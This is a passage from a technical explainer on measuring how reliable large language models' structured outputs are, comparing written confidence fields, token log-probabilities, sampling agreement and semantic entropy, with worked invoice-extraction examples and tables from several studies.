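| GPT-5.4, maths | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, facts | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, maths | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

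A confidence estimate made after solving a problem usually ranks problems better than one made beforehand, but the gain is mostly small. Across seven models and three tasks, AUROC rose in 20 of 21 cases. For the five open models the rise was between 0.02 and 0.08, and the standard deviations are often around 0.05, so the consistent direction is better evidence than any single difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain, on maths, where its estimates ranked problems no better than chance beforehand and reached an AUROC of 0.79 afterwards. It also had the only loss, on logic, where its AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.70.

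The two prompts differed in content as well as timing. The first told the model to think briefly about the complexity of the problem, the number of steps and the possible failures, while the second just asked for a probability. The numbers also came from separate calls, unlike the JSON fields that Cook and Song compare. The experiment therefore supports putting the confidence after the value, but it doesn't show how much a developer would gain by moving one field in a schema.

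The gain could well be small for extraction. Copying a total from an invoice takes little reasoning, so writing it out gives the model little new information, and Kale found smaller gains on factual recall than on maths. But Kale puts the cost of the later estimate at 2.3 to 2.5 times that of the earlier one because the model has to produce an answer first, and a structured record has to include the value anyway, so the later position adds no cost there.

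### A confidence field for grading student work

Burleigh, who works at the education company Khan Academy, tested a real confidence field. Students had solved a maths problem and then explained their reasoning to a chatbot. A model read the conversation and decided whether the student had met one criterion from a marking guide. Its response looked like this, with the values invented here:

```json
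{
  "1_Reasoning": "The student explains why the ratio stays the same.",
  "2_IsSatisfied": true,
  "3_Confidence": 85
}
```

The instruction for the last field was "What is the probability that your scoring judgment is correct?", on a scale from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (certain). Burleigh numbered the keys so that the model gave its reasoning and grade before its confidence. The numbers keep this order even if an interface sorts fields alphabetically, but a schema with ten or more fields would need "01", "02" and so on, because "10" sorts before "2".

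Three small models graded 2,100 decisions from 1,200 conversations. Three trained people had marked each decision, and the majority view counted as correct.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Different numbers used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 0.857 | 0.042 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 88.2% | 0.757 | 0.073 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 89.5% | 0.678 | 0.097 | 3 |

The three models have similar accuracy, but the same instruction produced very different confidence fields. Claude Haiku's numbers separated right grades from wrong ones well. GPT-5.4 nano used the most distinct values, but its numbers tended to be too low. Gemini Flash-Lite wrote only three different numbers in 2,100 decisions, all close to 100. Its ECE was still fairly low, at 0.097, mainly because the model was right nearly 90% of the time.

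Burleigh then used the field to decide which grades to pass to a larger model from the same company. He measured success with Cohen's kappa, which is agreement with the human markers after correcting for chance. For Claude, the best threshold was 0.77, which sent 7% of the grades to the larger model. This reached a kappa of 0.802, compared with 0.819 for the larger model alone, and cost 76% less. Haiku's kappa was only 0.211 on the grades below the threshold, compared with 0.831 on the ones it kept.

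GPT-5.4 nano's best threshold was 0.80, which sent 47% of grades to the larger model, so much of the saving was lost. With Gemini, even a threshold of 0.99 sent only 13%, and the combined system was measurably worse than the larger model alone. The three thresholds show that one chosen for one model may be useless for another. Burleigh chose them using grades that people had already marked, and a team without such data would have had to guess.

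The models wrote lower numbers on decisions that people found difficult. Haiku's average confidence was 0.909 where the three human markers agreed and 0.833 where they split two to one. For GPT-5.4 nano the averages were 0.824 and 0.769, and for Gemini they were 0.994 and 0.980. All three models also wrote lower numbers on decisions that took people longer. Burleigh cautions that the cause could be superficial, since a long conversation might both slow down human markers and lower the model's confidence.

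On the 213 split decisions, however, the numbers did little to distinguish right grades from wrong ones. AUROC fell to 0.620 for Haiku, 0.595 for GPT-5.4 nano and 0.512 for Gemini. Part of that fall is unavoidable, because a two-to-one vote is an unreliable standard of correctness. Results might differ with another prompt, since Burleigh tried only one wording and one position for the field.

### Style or information

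A sceptic could say that the number is just style, and that the model writes a high round number because confident answers usually come with one. The clustering, the ceiling rates in small models and the results on Humanity's Last Exam all support this view. On that exam, models whose accuracy differs tenfold may have similar average confidence.

But in most of these studies the number ranks answers better than chance, which it would not do if it were only style. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model stated its probability of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. The average was 0.617, but it resolved only nine, or about 10%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by writing 0.5 every time. Yet its AUROC was 0.714, above the 0.5 expected from chance. It resolved about 5%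 of the conjectures it rated in the 0.50s, 18% of those in the 0.70s and three of the eight in the 0.80s. Nine successes are too few to estimate these rates precisely, but they suggest that a number can be far too high and still be useful for deciding what to try first.

Whether the number is informative depends heavily on the model. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) tested somewhat older models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that models often get wrong. The AUROC of the written number was 0.842 for GPT-5 nano and 0.723 for the larger GPT-5, but 0.492 for Claude Sonnet 4, which is no better than guessing. ECE was 0.29 or worse for every model.

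Tao and colleagues also told the models to hedge in ordinary language when they were unsure, and used a small trained network to turn phrases such as "probably" into numbers. Claude Sonnet 4 reached an AUROC of 0.818 this way. Some of the gain may come from refusals to answer, which counted as a confidence of 0, but the result suggests that the model could signal uncertainty that the numeric format failed to capture. A model may therefore have information about its errors even when its confidence field is useless. For GPT-5, the written number was the better signal, and hedging lowered AUROC to 0.528.

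The numbers seem to carry more information about the question than about the answer. In Kim and Kang's supplied-answer test, the correct answer got the higher number in 32% of pairs and the same number in 46%. Counting ties as half, that is an AUROC of 0.55 for two answers to the same question. Across different questions, the models' numbers for their own answers reached an AUROC of 0.702. The two tests are not strictly comparable, because the first used answers from outside, but the difference is what we would expect if the models mainly recognised hard questions. Cacioli's results for seven small models also fit this explanation. The models' average confidence had a correlation of 0.50 with question difficulty, even though each model wrote nearly the same number every time. Confidence was also lower on decisions that divided Burleigh's markers, which fits the same explanation.

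For the Harlow invoice, this would mean that a good model might write a lower number beside 03/04/2026 than beside 25/04/2026, which has only one possible reading. That difference would be enough to send the ambiguous date to a person. But if the correct date is 4 March, the model might not write a higher number beside 4 March than it would beside 3 April.

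## Token probabilities and agreement among samples

If a model would date the Harlow invoice 4 March in 70% of runs and 3 April in 30%, that 70/30 split comes from its token probabilities, whatever number it writes in the confidence field. Token probability and sampling agreement are two ways to estimate this answer distribution. The weight of a value v is a sum over every output that gives v in the field:

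P(v | x) = Σ P(s | x), over all outputs s in which the field means v.

The sum includes outputs that write the date differently or reach it by different reasoning. Token probabilities cover only the output the model wrote. Sampling estimates the whole sum by running the model repeatedly and counting how often v appears.

### Scoring one field from its tokens

Interfaces that return token probabilities usually give them as logprobs, in one list for the entire output. A program then has to find the entries that belong to each field. *llm-structured-confidence*, a Python library written for this job,

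1. parses the JSON and notes which characters hold each value,
2. works out which characters each token covers,
3. keeps the tokens that belong to the value and drops quotes, braces and other structural tokens, and
4. combines the probabilities of the remaining tokens into a score.

In the library's example, a model labels a text about morning yoga "health and wellness", and the mean probability for that label is 0.8451.

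Most tokens in the Harlow record are keys and punctuation, which are almost certain once the record has begun, so including them in an average would push every score towards 1. But excluding the closing quotation mark can lose information. If the model gave 0.6 to that mark after "Harlow Paper" and 0.4 to " Ltd", the uncertainty about the vendor's name would appear only in the probability of the excluded mark.

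Tokens also don't always end where a value ends. Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025), in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, give an example from program code in which one token contains an opening parenthesis and an opening brace, which belong to different parts of the grammar. If a JSON token joins a quotation mark to the first letters of a value, the program has to keep both or drop both.

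The fourth step can use different rules. Suppose the Harlow schema accepts any text as a date, and the model writes "2026-03-04". The model gives "2026" a probability of 0.87 as the first token, because it could also start with the month, as in "March 4, 2026" or "April 3, 2026". After "2026-", it gives 0.70 to "03" and 0.30 to "04". The two hyphens and the final "04" each have a probability of almost 1.

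| Rule | Calculation | Score for 2026-03-04 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of logprobs | 0.87 × 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Mean of logprobs | fifth root of 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Minimum | smallest token probability | 0.70 |

The sum of the logprobs is the log of the probability of this exact text, and their mean is the log of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. In this example, the lowest token probability equals the probability the model assigns to 4 March, but only because all the uncertainty about the day falls on one token and all the uncertainty about the format falls on another.

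Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all its token probabilities. For commercial models, access depends on the provider. The library *llm-structured-confidence* supports responses from OpenAI, Google's Gemini, Vertex AI (Google's cloud platform) and LiteLLM, a wrapper for many providers. Its example requests the five most likely tokens at each position from GPT-4.1 mini. The same setting would reveal the 0.30 on "04" in the Harlow date. Some OpenAI and Google models therefore return logprobs, but others may not, so a team has to test the model it plans to use with structured output switched on.

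### Length and spelling

The sum and the mean give very different scores to long values. Suppose that every token in an invoice's vendor name and address has a probability of 0.98. Under the sum, a two-token name scores 0.96 and a twenty-token address scores 0.67. Under the mean, both score 0.98. If the remaining 2% is a chance of copying the wrong character, the address has more places to go wrong, and 0.67 is a fair score. If it is mostly a chance of writing "St" for "Street", the sum penalises the address for harmless variation.

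Averaging the log probabilities of a field's tokens can hide one very uncertain token. For example, a ten-token account number might have nine tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.50. Converted back to probabilities, the sum of the logs gives 0.46, the minimum gives 0.50, and the mean gives 0.92. Only the mean would pass a threshold of 0.90.

The mean also depends on how the model splits text into tokens. If every character of 2026-03-04 were its own token, with the same uncertainty in the same places, the sum would still give 0.61, but the mean would rise from 0.91 to 0.95. A threshold tuned on one model's mean may therefore not suit another model.

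Alternative spellings cause a different problem, because they compete for probability. Consider an invoice dated "Feb 12, 2024" and a schema with no fixed date format. With invented figures:

| Text in the field | Probability |
|---|---|
| 12 Feb 2024 | 0.50 |
| 2024-02-12 | 0.45 |
| 2024-12-02 | 0.05 |

The model writes "12 Feb 2024", and the probabilities of its tokens multiply to 0.50, but the model's total probability for that date, across all spellings, is 0.95. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes the general problem that token probabilities mix uncertainty about the meaning with uncertainty about the phrasing. If the prompt asked for YYYY-MM-DD, nearly all the probability for 12 February would move to a single spelling, and the token score would be close to 0.95.

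Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave the model lettered options in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, an early study from Anthropic. They did not expect calibrated answers without visible options, because "Washington" would compete for probability with "George Washington, the first US president". With the options listed, their largest models, of up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions.

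A field with a few short codes, such as "USD" and "CAD", comes close to this format. If each code starts with a different token, the probabilities at that one position give nearly the whole answer distribution in a single run. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, 2026) does this with rating scales, using the probability of every rating from 1 to 5 or 1 to 9. The spread of these probabilities tended to separate ambiguous items from easy ones. The calculation is more complicated when labels have several tokens and start with the same one.

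### Asking whether the value is true

Kadavath and colleagues also tested a score that does not depend on how likely the model is to produce the answer's exact wording. They showed the model a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. The score, which they called P(True), is the probability of "(A)" as the next token. "12 Feb 2024" and "2024-02-12" can both have a high P(True) because each is scored separately, so the two formats don't have to split one total probability.

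P(True) is a judgement on a finished value, not an estimate of the answer distribution. It is much like written confidence from a second call, but it comes from a token probability, so it can take any value between 0 and 1 and doesn't cluster at round numbers.

In the 2022 experiments, P(True) was poorly calibrated without worked examples in the prompt, and was close to 0.5 for typical answers. Adding twenty worked examples helped, though they seemed to improve calibration more than ranking. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were considerably more accurate than answers overall. The models were better at judging smaller models' answers than their own, which Kadavath and colleagues thought might be because a model tends to rate its own errors as plausible.

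Performance also improved when the prompt listed five sampled answers to the question before asking about one of them. The gain was clear for short answers and smaller for long ones, such as programs and worked maths solutions. For the Harlow invoice, such a prompt might list 4 March four times and 3 April once, and then ask whether 4 March is correct. This lets the model use the sampled answers in its judgement, but it requires five runs and an extra question for each field. The models tested are now several generations old, so the results are better evidence that the method helps than of how accurate it would be today.

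### How masking changes the probabilities

Constrained decoding also distorts token probabilities, because the mask removes tokens that cannot lead to a valid output but does not account for how likely the model is to continue validly after each remaining token.

Suppose a schema's field for the seller's legal form allows only "Limited company" and "Sole trader". The invoice appears to come from a limited liability partnership, which is not on the list. Without the mask, the model would start the value with "Limited" 60% of the time, but continue with " company" in only 10% of those cases. It would start with "Sole" 40% of the time and continue with " trader" in 90% of those cases.

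The model would therefore write "Limited company" with probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and "Sole trader" with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The probabilities of the valid outputs add up to 0.42, and "Limited company" makes up 0.06 / 0.42 ≈ 0.14 of that total.

The mask produces a different result. Both "Limited" and "Sole" can begin a valid value, so the software blocks neither, and the model picks "Limited" with probability 0.6. If it does, the software blocks " liability" and every other continuation except " company", which raises the probability of " company" from 0.1 to 1.

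| Value | First token | Valid continuation | Share of valid outputs | Probability with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited company | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.6 |
| Sole trader | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.4 |

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, give the general rule. To keep the model's own proportions among valid outputs, the software would have to choose each token with a probability proportional to

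P(token | text so far) × c,

where c is the chance that the model, writing freely after that token, would end up with a valid output. Masking in effect sets c to 1 for every token that could still lead to a valid output, however unlikely that is. Calculating c exactly would mean adding up all possible continuations, which is not feasible for a real model.

Park and colleagues asked a model for a binary string ending in 1, and without constraints it produced one about 90% of the time. When they imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and five-digit binary strings starting with 1, the rate fell to 30%. The model often began with 0, after which the grammar allowed only 00000.

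A formula from Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, shows where the extra probability comes from. They call the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t the feasible mass, αₜ. For any valid output,

probability with the mask = probability without the mask / (α₁ · α₂ · … · αₙ).

For "Limited company", the feasible mass is 1 at the first token and 0.1 at the second, which gives 0.06 / 0.1 = 0.6. The division raises a value's probability most where the mask removed the most probability. A token score can therefore be high because the schema ruled out the answer that the model would otherwise have given. A developer who reads logprobs needs to know whether the interface calculates them before or after the mask, since the second token here has a probability of 0.1 before it and 1 after it.

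Repeated sampling has the same problem if every run uses the same mask. About six runs in ten would output "Limited company", so agreement would also be 0.6. Sampling without the mask and discarding invalid records would recover the shares of 0.14 and 0.86, but this becomes very slow when most of the model's outputs are invalid.

Park and colleagues' own correction learns from earlier samples which tokens tend to lead to invalid text, but it was sometimes still far from the right distribution after 2,000 samples. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small model once per grammar to estimate c from the program's place in the grammar. On average, the best versions of this method came four to five times closer to the right distribution than plain masking, as measured by KL divergence. They took at most 1.25 times as long as plain masking, while the earlier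 method took up to 20 times as long. These tests used logical formulas and database queries, so the gain for JSON extraction is unknown.

For most schemas, an easier remedy is to add an option such as "Other" and list the options in the prompt. The model is then more likely to write valid text even without the mask, so the mask has less to change.

### How much accuracy masking costs

Reddy and colleagues measured how masking affects the accuracy of six open models on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems. They compared a plain prompt, a prompt that described the required JSON, and the same JSON prompt with masking. The figures are percentages of correct final answers.

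| Model size (parameters) | Plain prompt | JSON prompt | JSON prompt and mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 24.6 | 20.6 | 6.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 41.4 | 15.0 |
| 3 billion | 54.2 | 50.3 | 33.4 |
| 7 billion | 71.4 | 71.2 | 43.6 |
| 8 billion | 39.2 | 38.0 | 28.6 |
| 14 billion | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.6 |

Describing the JSON lowered scores by at most 5.2 points, while the mask lowered them by a further 9 to 28. Reddy and colleagues conclude that the masking itself causes the decline.

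The comparison probably overstates what a developer would lose by masking, because it counted unmasked answers as correct even when their JSON was invalid. Another of their tests counted only answers that were both correct and valid. On that measure, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% on MATH500 with a prompt alone and 47.6% with masking, and the two methods were within four points for all six models. Many of the correct answers that masking lost may therefore have been in outputs that software couldn't parse.

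The distortion is also milder in extraction than in mathematics. When a model copies an invoice total into a record described in the prompt, most of its probability is likely already on valid tokens. The distortion should be largest in fields with a fixed list of options that omits the right one.

### Near-certainty after reasoning

Reddy and colleagues' remedy is to let the model write a free-form draft first and then produce the JSON with the draft in its context. On a set of school maths problems, this raised the smallest model's accuracy from 15.2% to 39.0%. It also changes the meaning of the answer's token probability, which is now conditional on the draft.

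They illustrate this with the equation 3(2x − 1) = 81. Under plain masking, the model gave the wrong answer 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, with a probability of 0.46. With a draft in context, it gave the correct answer, 14, with a probability of 1.0. The model had already solved the problem in the draft and only had to copy the result into the answer field. Had the draft concluded that x was 27, the model would probably have copied 27 with a similarly high probability.

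For an answer v that follows some reasoning z, the weight in the answer distribution is

P(v | x) = Σ P(z | x) · P(v | x, z), over all reasoning texts z.

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the token probability of the answer is conditional on the one reasoning text it happened to write. Suppose the Harlow record begins with a reasoning field, which concludes "4 March" in seven runs out of ten and "3 April" in the other three. If the date field then copies the conclusion with a probability of 0.99, the score is 0.99 for either date. The 70/30 split occurs earlier, at the point in the reasoning where the model first commits to one date.

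The same should hold for models that reason at length before they start the record, even if the provider hides that reasoning. Reddy and colleagues show the effect in a single example, so the size of the problem in practice is uncertain. The formula implies that repeated runs can reveal the split only if they generate the reasoning again, because regenerating just the final record would repeat the same conclusion.

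### Agreement field by field

A program measures sampling agreement in a record by comparing the repeated runs one field at a time. Lists need an extra rule for matching entries, because the second line item in one run may be the third in another.

Suppose that five runs on the Harlow invoice return these dates:

| Run | Date as written | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2026-03-04 | 4 March |
| 2 | March 4, 2026 | 4 March |
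| 3 | 2026-03-04 | 4 March |
| 4 | 2026-04-03 | 3 April |
| 5 | 4 Mar 2026 | 4 March |

If the program compares the text exactly, the most common date has an agreement of 2/5, or 0.4. If it converts the dates to one format first, 4 March has 4/5, or 0.8. Dates and amounts are easy to convert, but conversion can hide ambiguity. If some runs copied "03/04/2026", a date parser set to American order would count them all as 4 March, and the agreement score would be too high because the order of day and month is still in doubt.

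Free text needs a way to tell whether two answers mean the same thing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced a widely used method. It samples several answers and groups those that entail each other: if A implies B and B implies A, they share a meaning. It then adds up the probabilities within each group and calculates the entropy of the groups, which it calls semantic entropy:

SE = −Σ P(group) · log₂ P(group).

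*A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) uses the share of samples in each group as its probability, so it needs no logprobs. In the Harlow example the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, which gives

SE = −(0.8 · log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 · log₂ 0.2) = 0.72 bits.

Treating every spelling as a separate answer would give shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and an entropy of 1.92 bits. Most of that larger figure comes from differences in date format. If all five runs gave the same date, in any mix of formats, semantic entropy would be 0.

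Agreement is the share of runs that return a particular value, while entropy measures how the runs are spread across all the values returned for a field. Five runs that split three to two and five that split three to one to one both give the leading value an agreement of 0.6, but their entropies are 0.97 and 1.37 bits, because the second set has more competing values. If five runs split four to one between 4 March and 3 April, the entropy is 0.72 bits whichever date the record finally contains, but agreement is 0.8 for the majority date and 0.2 for the other. Agreement is therefore the more natural score to put beside a value.

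The grouping can itself be wrong. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared automatic groups with those of a human rater. Methods based on a language model, an entailment model and text embeddings scored between 0.60 and 0.89, depending on the measure, where 1 is a perfect match. Grouping can be hard in a vendor field, for example, because "Harlow Paper Ltd" and "Harlow Paper" may be the same firm or two related ones, and whether the difference matters depends only on the purpose of the database.

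### Few samples, temperature and cost

With five runs, agreement can only be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0, and chance strongly affects which value results. If the model's true weight for 4 March is 0.7, all five runs give 4 March about 17% of the time, and a majority give 3 April about 16% of the time. The standard error of an agreement score is √(p(1 − p) / N), where p is the true weight and N is the number of runs. For p = 0.7 and five runs, it is 0.20. Reducing it to 0.05 would take 84 runs.

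This matters in extraction, where most fields are easy and the useful distinctions lie near the top of the scale. If the model returns a value with probability 0.99, five runs will all agree on it 95% of the time. If the probability is 0.90, they will still all agree on it 59% of the time. Perfect agreement across five runs therefore doesn't separate a 1% chance of a different answer from a 10% chance.

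The answers also depend on the sampling temperature T. Before each draw, the software raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. For the token that decides between March and April:

| Temperature | 03 (4 March) | 04 (3 April) |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

At a temperature close to 0, the runs agree because the software always takes the most likely token, so their agreement doesn't show how close the alternatives were. At a temperature of 1, the software samples from the model's own probabilities, but these may already be too extreme. Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested a model that they had trained further with human feedback and found that it was very poorly calibrated. They write that such training tends to concentrate probability on the behaviour that earned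 the most reward. Setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected the calibration on three tests.

Sampling complete records at a high temperature creates new errors. If each correct token in a twenty-token address has a probability of 0.99 and a single rival has 0.01, the model copies the whole address correctly 82% of the time at a temperature of 1, but only 15% of the time at 2. The address then looks highly uncertain, although every token was nearly certain at a temperature of 1. The correction by Kadavath and colleagues avoids this problem because it adjusts probabilities the model has already assigned to a fixed set of options.

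Cost limits the number of runs, since five runs produce about five times the output, including any reasoning before the answer. The extra runs can also improve the values, because a program can keep the most common answer. In Reddy and colleagues' tests with masking, choosing the most common of 13 answers raised average accuracy from 64% to 73% on the school maths problems and from 29% to 37% on MATH500. The gains flattened at around seven samples, so much of the improvement in accuracy comes well before agreement becomes a precise measure of weight.

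### Disagreement without error and error without disagreement

Low agreement doesn't always mean that a value is wrong. Kadavath and colleagues give an example from Owain Evans in which a model has to name a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picked a number at random would be right about three times in four, but its answers would rarely match. The same could happen with a "phone" field if an invoice lists two telephone numbers. One run might copy the office number and the next the mobile, and both would be correct unless the schema said which one to take. Low agreement would then be a sign of an unclear instruction.

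The opposite case, in which the model writes the same wrong date in every run, is more dangerous for a developer who accepts values automatically. This happens with the European version of the Harlow invoice. Agreement is 1.0, semantic entropy is 0, and the token probability of the date is close to 1 unless spelling variants reduce it.

Semantic entropy misses such an error because it is computed from a single model's weights. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) shows that semantic entropy equals the part of total uncertainty that remains when the model is fixed. The other part is disagreement among models, which, according to the paper, is particularly hard to estimate for models with billions of parameters.

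Drawing more samples doesn't help, since a hundred identical wrong dates only make the estimate of 1.0 more precise. A higher temperature might occasionally produce 3 April, but it would also add variation to fields the model had read correctly.

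## Written numbers, token probabilities and sampling compared on structured outputs

For a field with a fixed list of options, token probabilities rank answers better than written numbers or repeated runs do, at least in open-weight models. The evidence comes from Cook and Song at the University of Sheffield, who tested eleven such models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on five datasets:

- Banking77 sorts messages from bank customers into 77 intents.
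- CLINC150 sorts requests to a virtual assistant into 151 classes.
- 20 Newsgroups has 20 forum topics.
- SST-5 grades film reviews in five steps, from "very negative" to "very positive".
- FEVER asks whether some evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does neither.

The models saw no worked examples and did not reason before answering. For written confidence, they returned JSON with a label and a percentage, in either order. In another version, they chose one of five phrases, from "Not at all confident" to "Completely confident", which the program converted to 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. The sampling and P(True) tests used plain-text labels. The averages below cover nine models and exclude two small Llama models, which got 25% and 49% of the plain-text labels right.

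| Score | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage before the label | 0.719 | 0.618 | 0.217 |
| Percentage after the label | 0.722 | 0.658 | 0.212 |
| Phrase after the label | 0.723 | 0.636 | 0.150 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.724 | 0.569 | 0.254 |
| P(True) | 0.724 | 0.741 | 0.227 |
| Label likelihood, plain text | 0.723 | 0.764 | 0.223 |
| Label likelihood, JSON | 0.713 | 0.760 | 0.222 |

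Putting the percentage after the label raised AUROC in all eleven models, by between 0.004 (Gemma 4 31B) and 0.136 (Qwen 2.5 7B). This comparison is closer than Kale's experiment to the choice a developer faces, because both numbers came from the same kind of JSON record and only the field order changed. The gain was small, and the percentage placed after the label still ranked answers much less well than the token-based scores.

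The phrases had the best ECE of any method, but they ranked answers slightly worse than percentages did. Part of the ECE gain may come from the conversion table. On a dataset where a model is right 72% of the time, choosing "Very confident" for every answer would give a confidence of 0.80 and an ECE of 0.08 without ranking the answers. Cook and Song advise against choosing a method on calibration alone.

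### The label trie

The label likelihoods in the table come from a trie, a tree that merges the shared beginnings of the labels. In SST-5, "very negative" and "very positive" share their first token, so they share a branch. With made-up probabilities for one review, the trie looks like this:

```
start
 ├─ negative  0.50                      negative       0.50
 ├─ neutral   0.15                      neutral        0.15
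 ├─ positive  0.05                      positive       0.05
 └─ very      0.30 ─┬─ negative  0.90   very negative  0.27
                    └─ positive  0.10   very positive  0.03
```

The program runs the network at each branching point, reads the probabilities of the allowed tokens and multiplies them along each path. It then divides each label's likelihood by the total for all labels. Here the model picks "negative" with a confidence of 0.50, and "very negative" is the second most likely label. Ten samples would roughly estimate the same distribution, which the program calculates directly using the trie.

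Dividing by the total also corrects the distortion from masking, because it gives each label its share of the total probability of valid outputs. In the earlier example of the seller's legal form, it would give "Limited company" 0.14 instead of 0.6. Cook and Song also tested a version that rescales the probabilities at each branching point, as masking does, and its AUROC was 0.763, against 0.764 for the corrected version. Masking therefore barely harmed the ranking in these tasks, probably because the prompt listed every label and the models already put most of their probability on valid ones.

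Many tokens in a long label are determined by the ones before them. Once the output contains enough of "activate_my_card" to rule out the other 76 intents, only one continuation is possible. Skipping the determined tokens removed 96% of the decoding steps on Banking77 and 92% on CLINC150, with no loss of AUROC.

Forced tokens can also distort a score that averages over a label's length. Averaging this way in JSON lowered Gemma 4 E4B's accuracy from 0.715 to 0.508, presumably because near-certain forced tokens raised the averages of long labels. Averaging only over the branching points brought accuracy back to 0.713.

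Replacing each label with a letter reduces the work to a single step. AUROC stayed at about 0.76, but accuracy fell by three to six points, so the letters made the task itself harder.

A trie needs a complete list of the possible values, so it would suit the currency field in the Harlow record but not the vendor's name.

### Open models against Jev

Cook and Song compared their best results with Jev 1.13.0, a commercial classifier from TypeSafe AI. Jev returns a probability for each of up to 255 labels, and TypeSafe AI trained it with reinforcement learning aimed at calibrated decisions.

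| System and score | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13.0 | 0.788 | 0.801 | 0.086 | 0.134 |
| Gemma 4 31B, label likelihood in JSON | 0.802 | 0.775 | 0.190 | 0.190 |
| Gemma 4 31B, phrase after the label | 0.802 | 0.673 | 0.107 | 0.140 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, label likelihood | 0.751 | 0.793 | 0.053 | 0.142 |

No open model matched Jev on both accuracy and AUROC, though several came close. The comparison favours the open models, because Cook and Song used the same test data to pick these rows from more than 300 combinations of model and method. However, TypeSafe AI has not published Jev's training data, so Jev may have seen these public datasets in training, which would favour Jev.

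The choice of measure matters a lot when comparing the two Gemma rows. The phrases give a Brier score close to Jev's, but the label likelihoods separate right labels from wrong ones far better. A team with examples whose correct labels are known should prefer the likelihoods, because it can use those examples to recalibrate them.

### Invoice fields read by GPT-4o

In extraction, a value can also be wrong because the page was hard to read. In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026), who works at the software company Perfios Software Solutions, proposes a scoring system called ExtractConf. Kumar tested confidence scores on DocILE, a set of 6,680 real business invoices with 55 kinds of field. GPT-4o, now an old model, got about 73% of the experiment's 1,339 field values right. Kumar trained classifiers on 1,072 of these values and tested every score on the other 267.

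| Score | Needs marked data | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written confidence, 0–100 | No | 0.692 | 0.163 |
| Mean logprob | No | 0.705 | 0.245 |
| Agreement among five samples | No | 0.744 | 0.075 |
| Classifier on agreement between two different prompts | Yes | 0.828 | 0.207 |
| Classifier on logprob and entropy statistics | Yes | 0.880 | 0.180 |
| Classifier on text recognition | Yes | 0.896 | 0.197 |
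| Classifier on all 40 signals | Yes | 0.928 | 0.199 |

The test set has only about 71 wrong values, so an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.03 by a standard approximation, or more if errors cluster within invoices. That standard error is too large to rank the first three scores, but the gap between them and the trained classifiers is too large to be due to chance.

ExtractConf runs GPT-4o on each document twice, once to fill in each field of the schema and once to scan the document and list the values it finds. Kumar expects the first prompt to produce invented values for missing fields and the second to miss inconspicuous values, so disagreement between the two outputs is informative. A classifier that used only this agreement and the field type reached 0.828, with two calls instead of five. This suggests that varying the prompt reveals more than repeating it, although the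 classifier also had the advantage of labeled data.

For each call, the logprob classifier used the mean, minimum, 10th percentile and standard deviation of the logprobs, and the mean, maximum and 90th percentile of the per-token entropy. The jump from 0.705 to 0.880 suggests that a plain average discards useful signal, as it did for the account number with nine tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.50. But the classifier also used a second call, the type of field and 1,072 marked values. Kumar does not report a classifier trained on one call's logprobs alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from not averaging.

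The text-recognition classifier did about as well without any token probabilities. Amazon's Textract service read each page separately and gave a confidence for every word. The classifier used the word confidences in the area around the field, how closely the recognised words matched GPT-4o's value, and whether that value appeared anywhere on the page. If a bad scan turns the Harlow total into $1,430.00, a model that copies those characters can be nearly certain of every token and still be wrong. A measure of legibility can reveal damage that the model doesn't detect and that its token probabilities therefore don't reflect.

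The results only partly support Kumar's conclusion that extraction errors come from the document and not from the model. The two most influential signals in the full system measure how many of the recognised words near the field closely match the extracted value. A poor match can mean a bad scan, but it can also mean that GPT-4o made the value up. Textract therefore partly serves to provide a second reading of the document, and its success shows that it is useful to check a field against something outside the language model.

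Kumar's headline results include 99.1% accuracy when the full system accepts the top 80% of fields, but that figure can't be right as stated. Since 73.3% of all fields are correct, even a perfect ranking could reach only 73.3 / 80 = 91.6% accuracy on the top 80%. Reaching 99.1% would require accepting a smaller share of fields.

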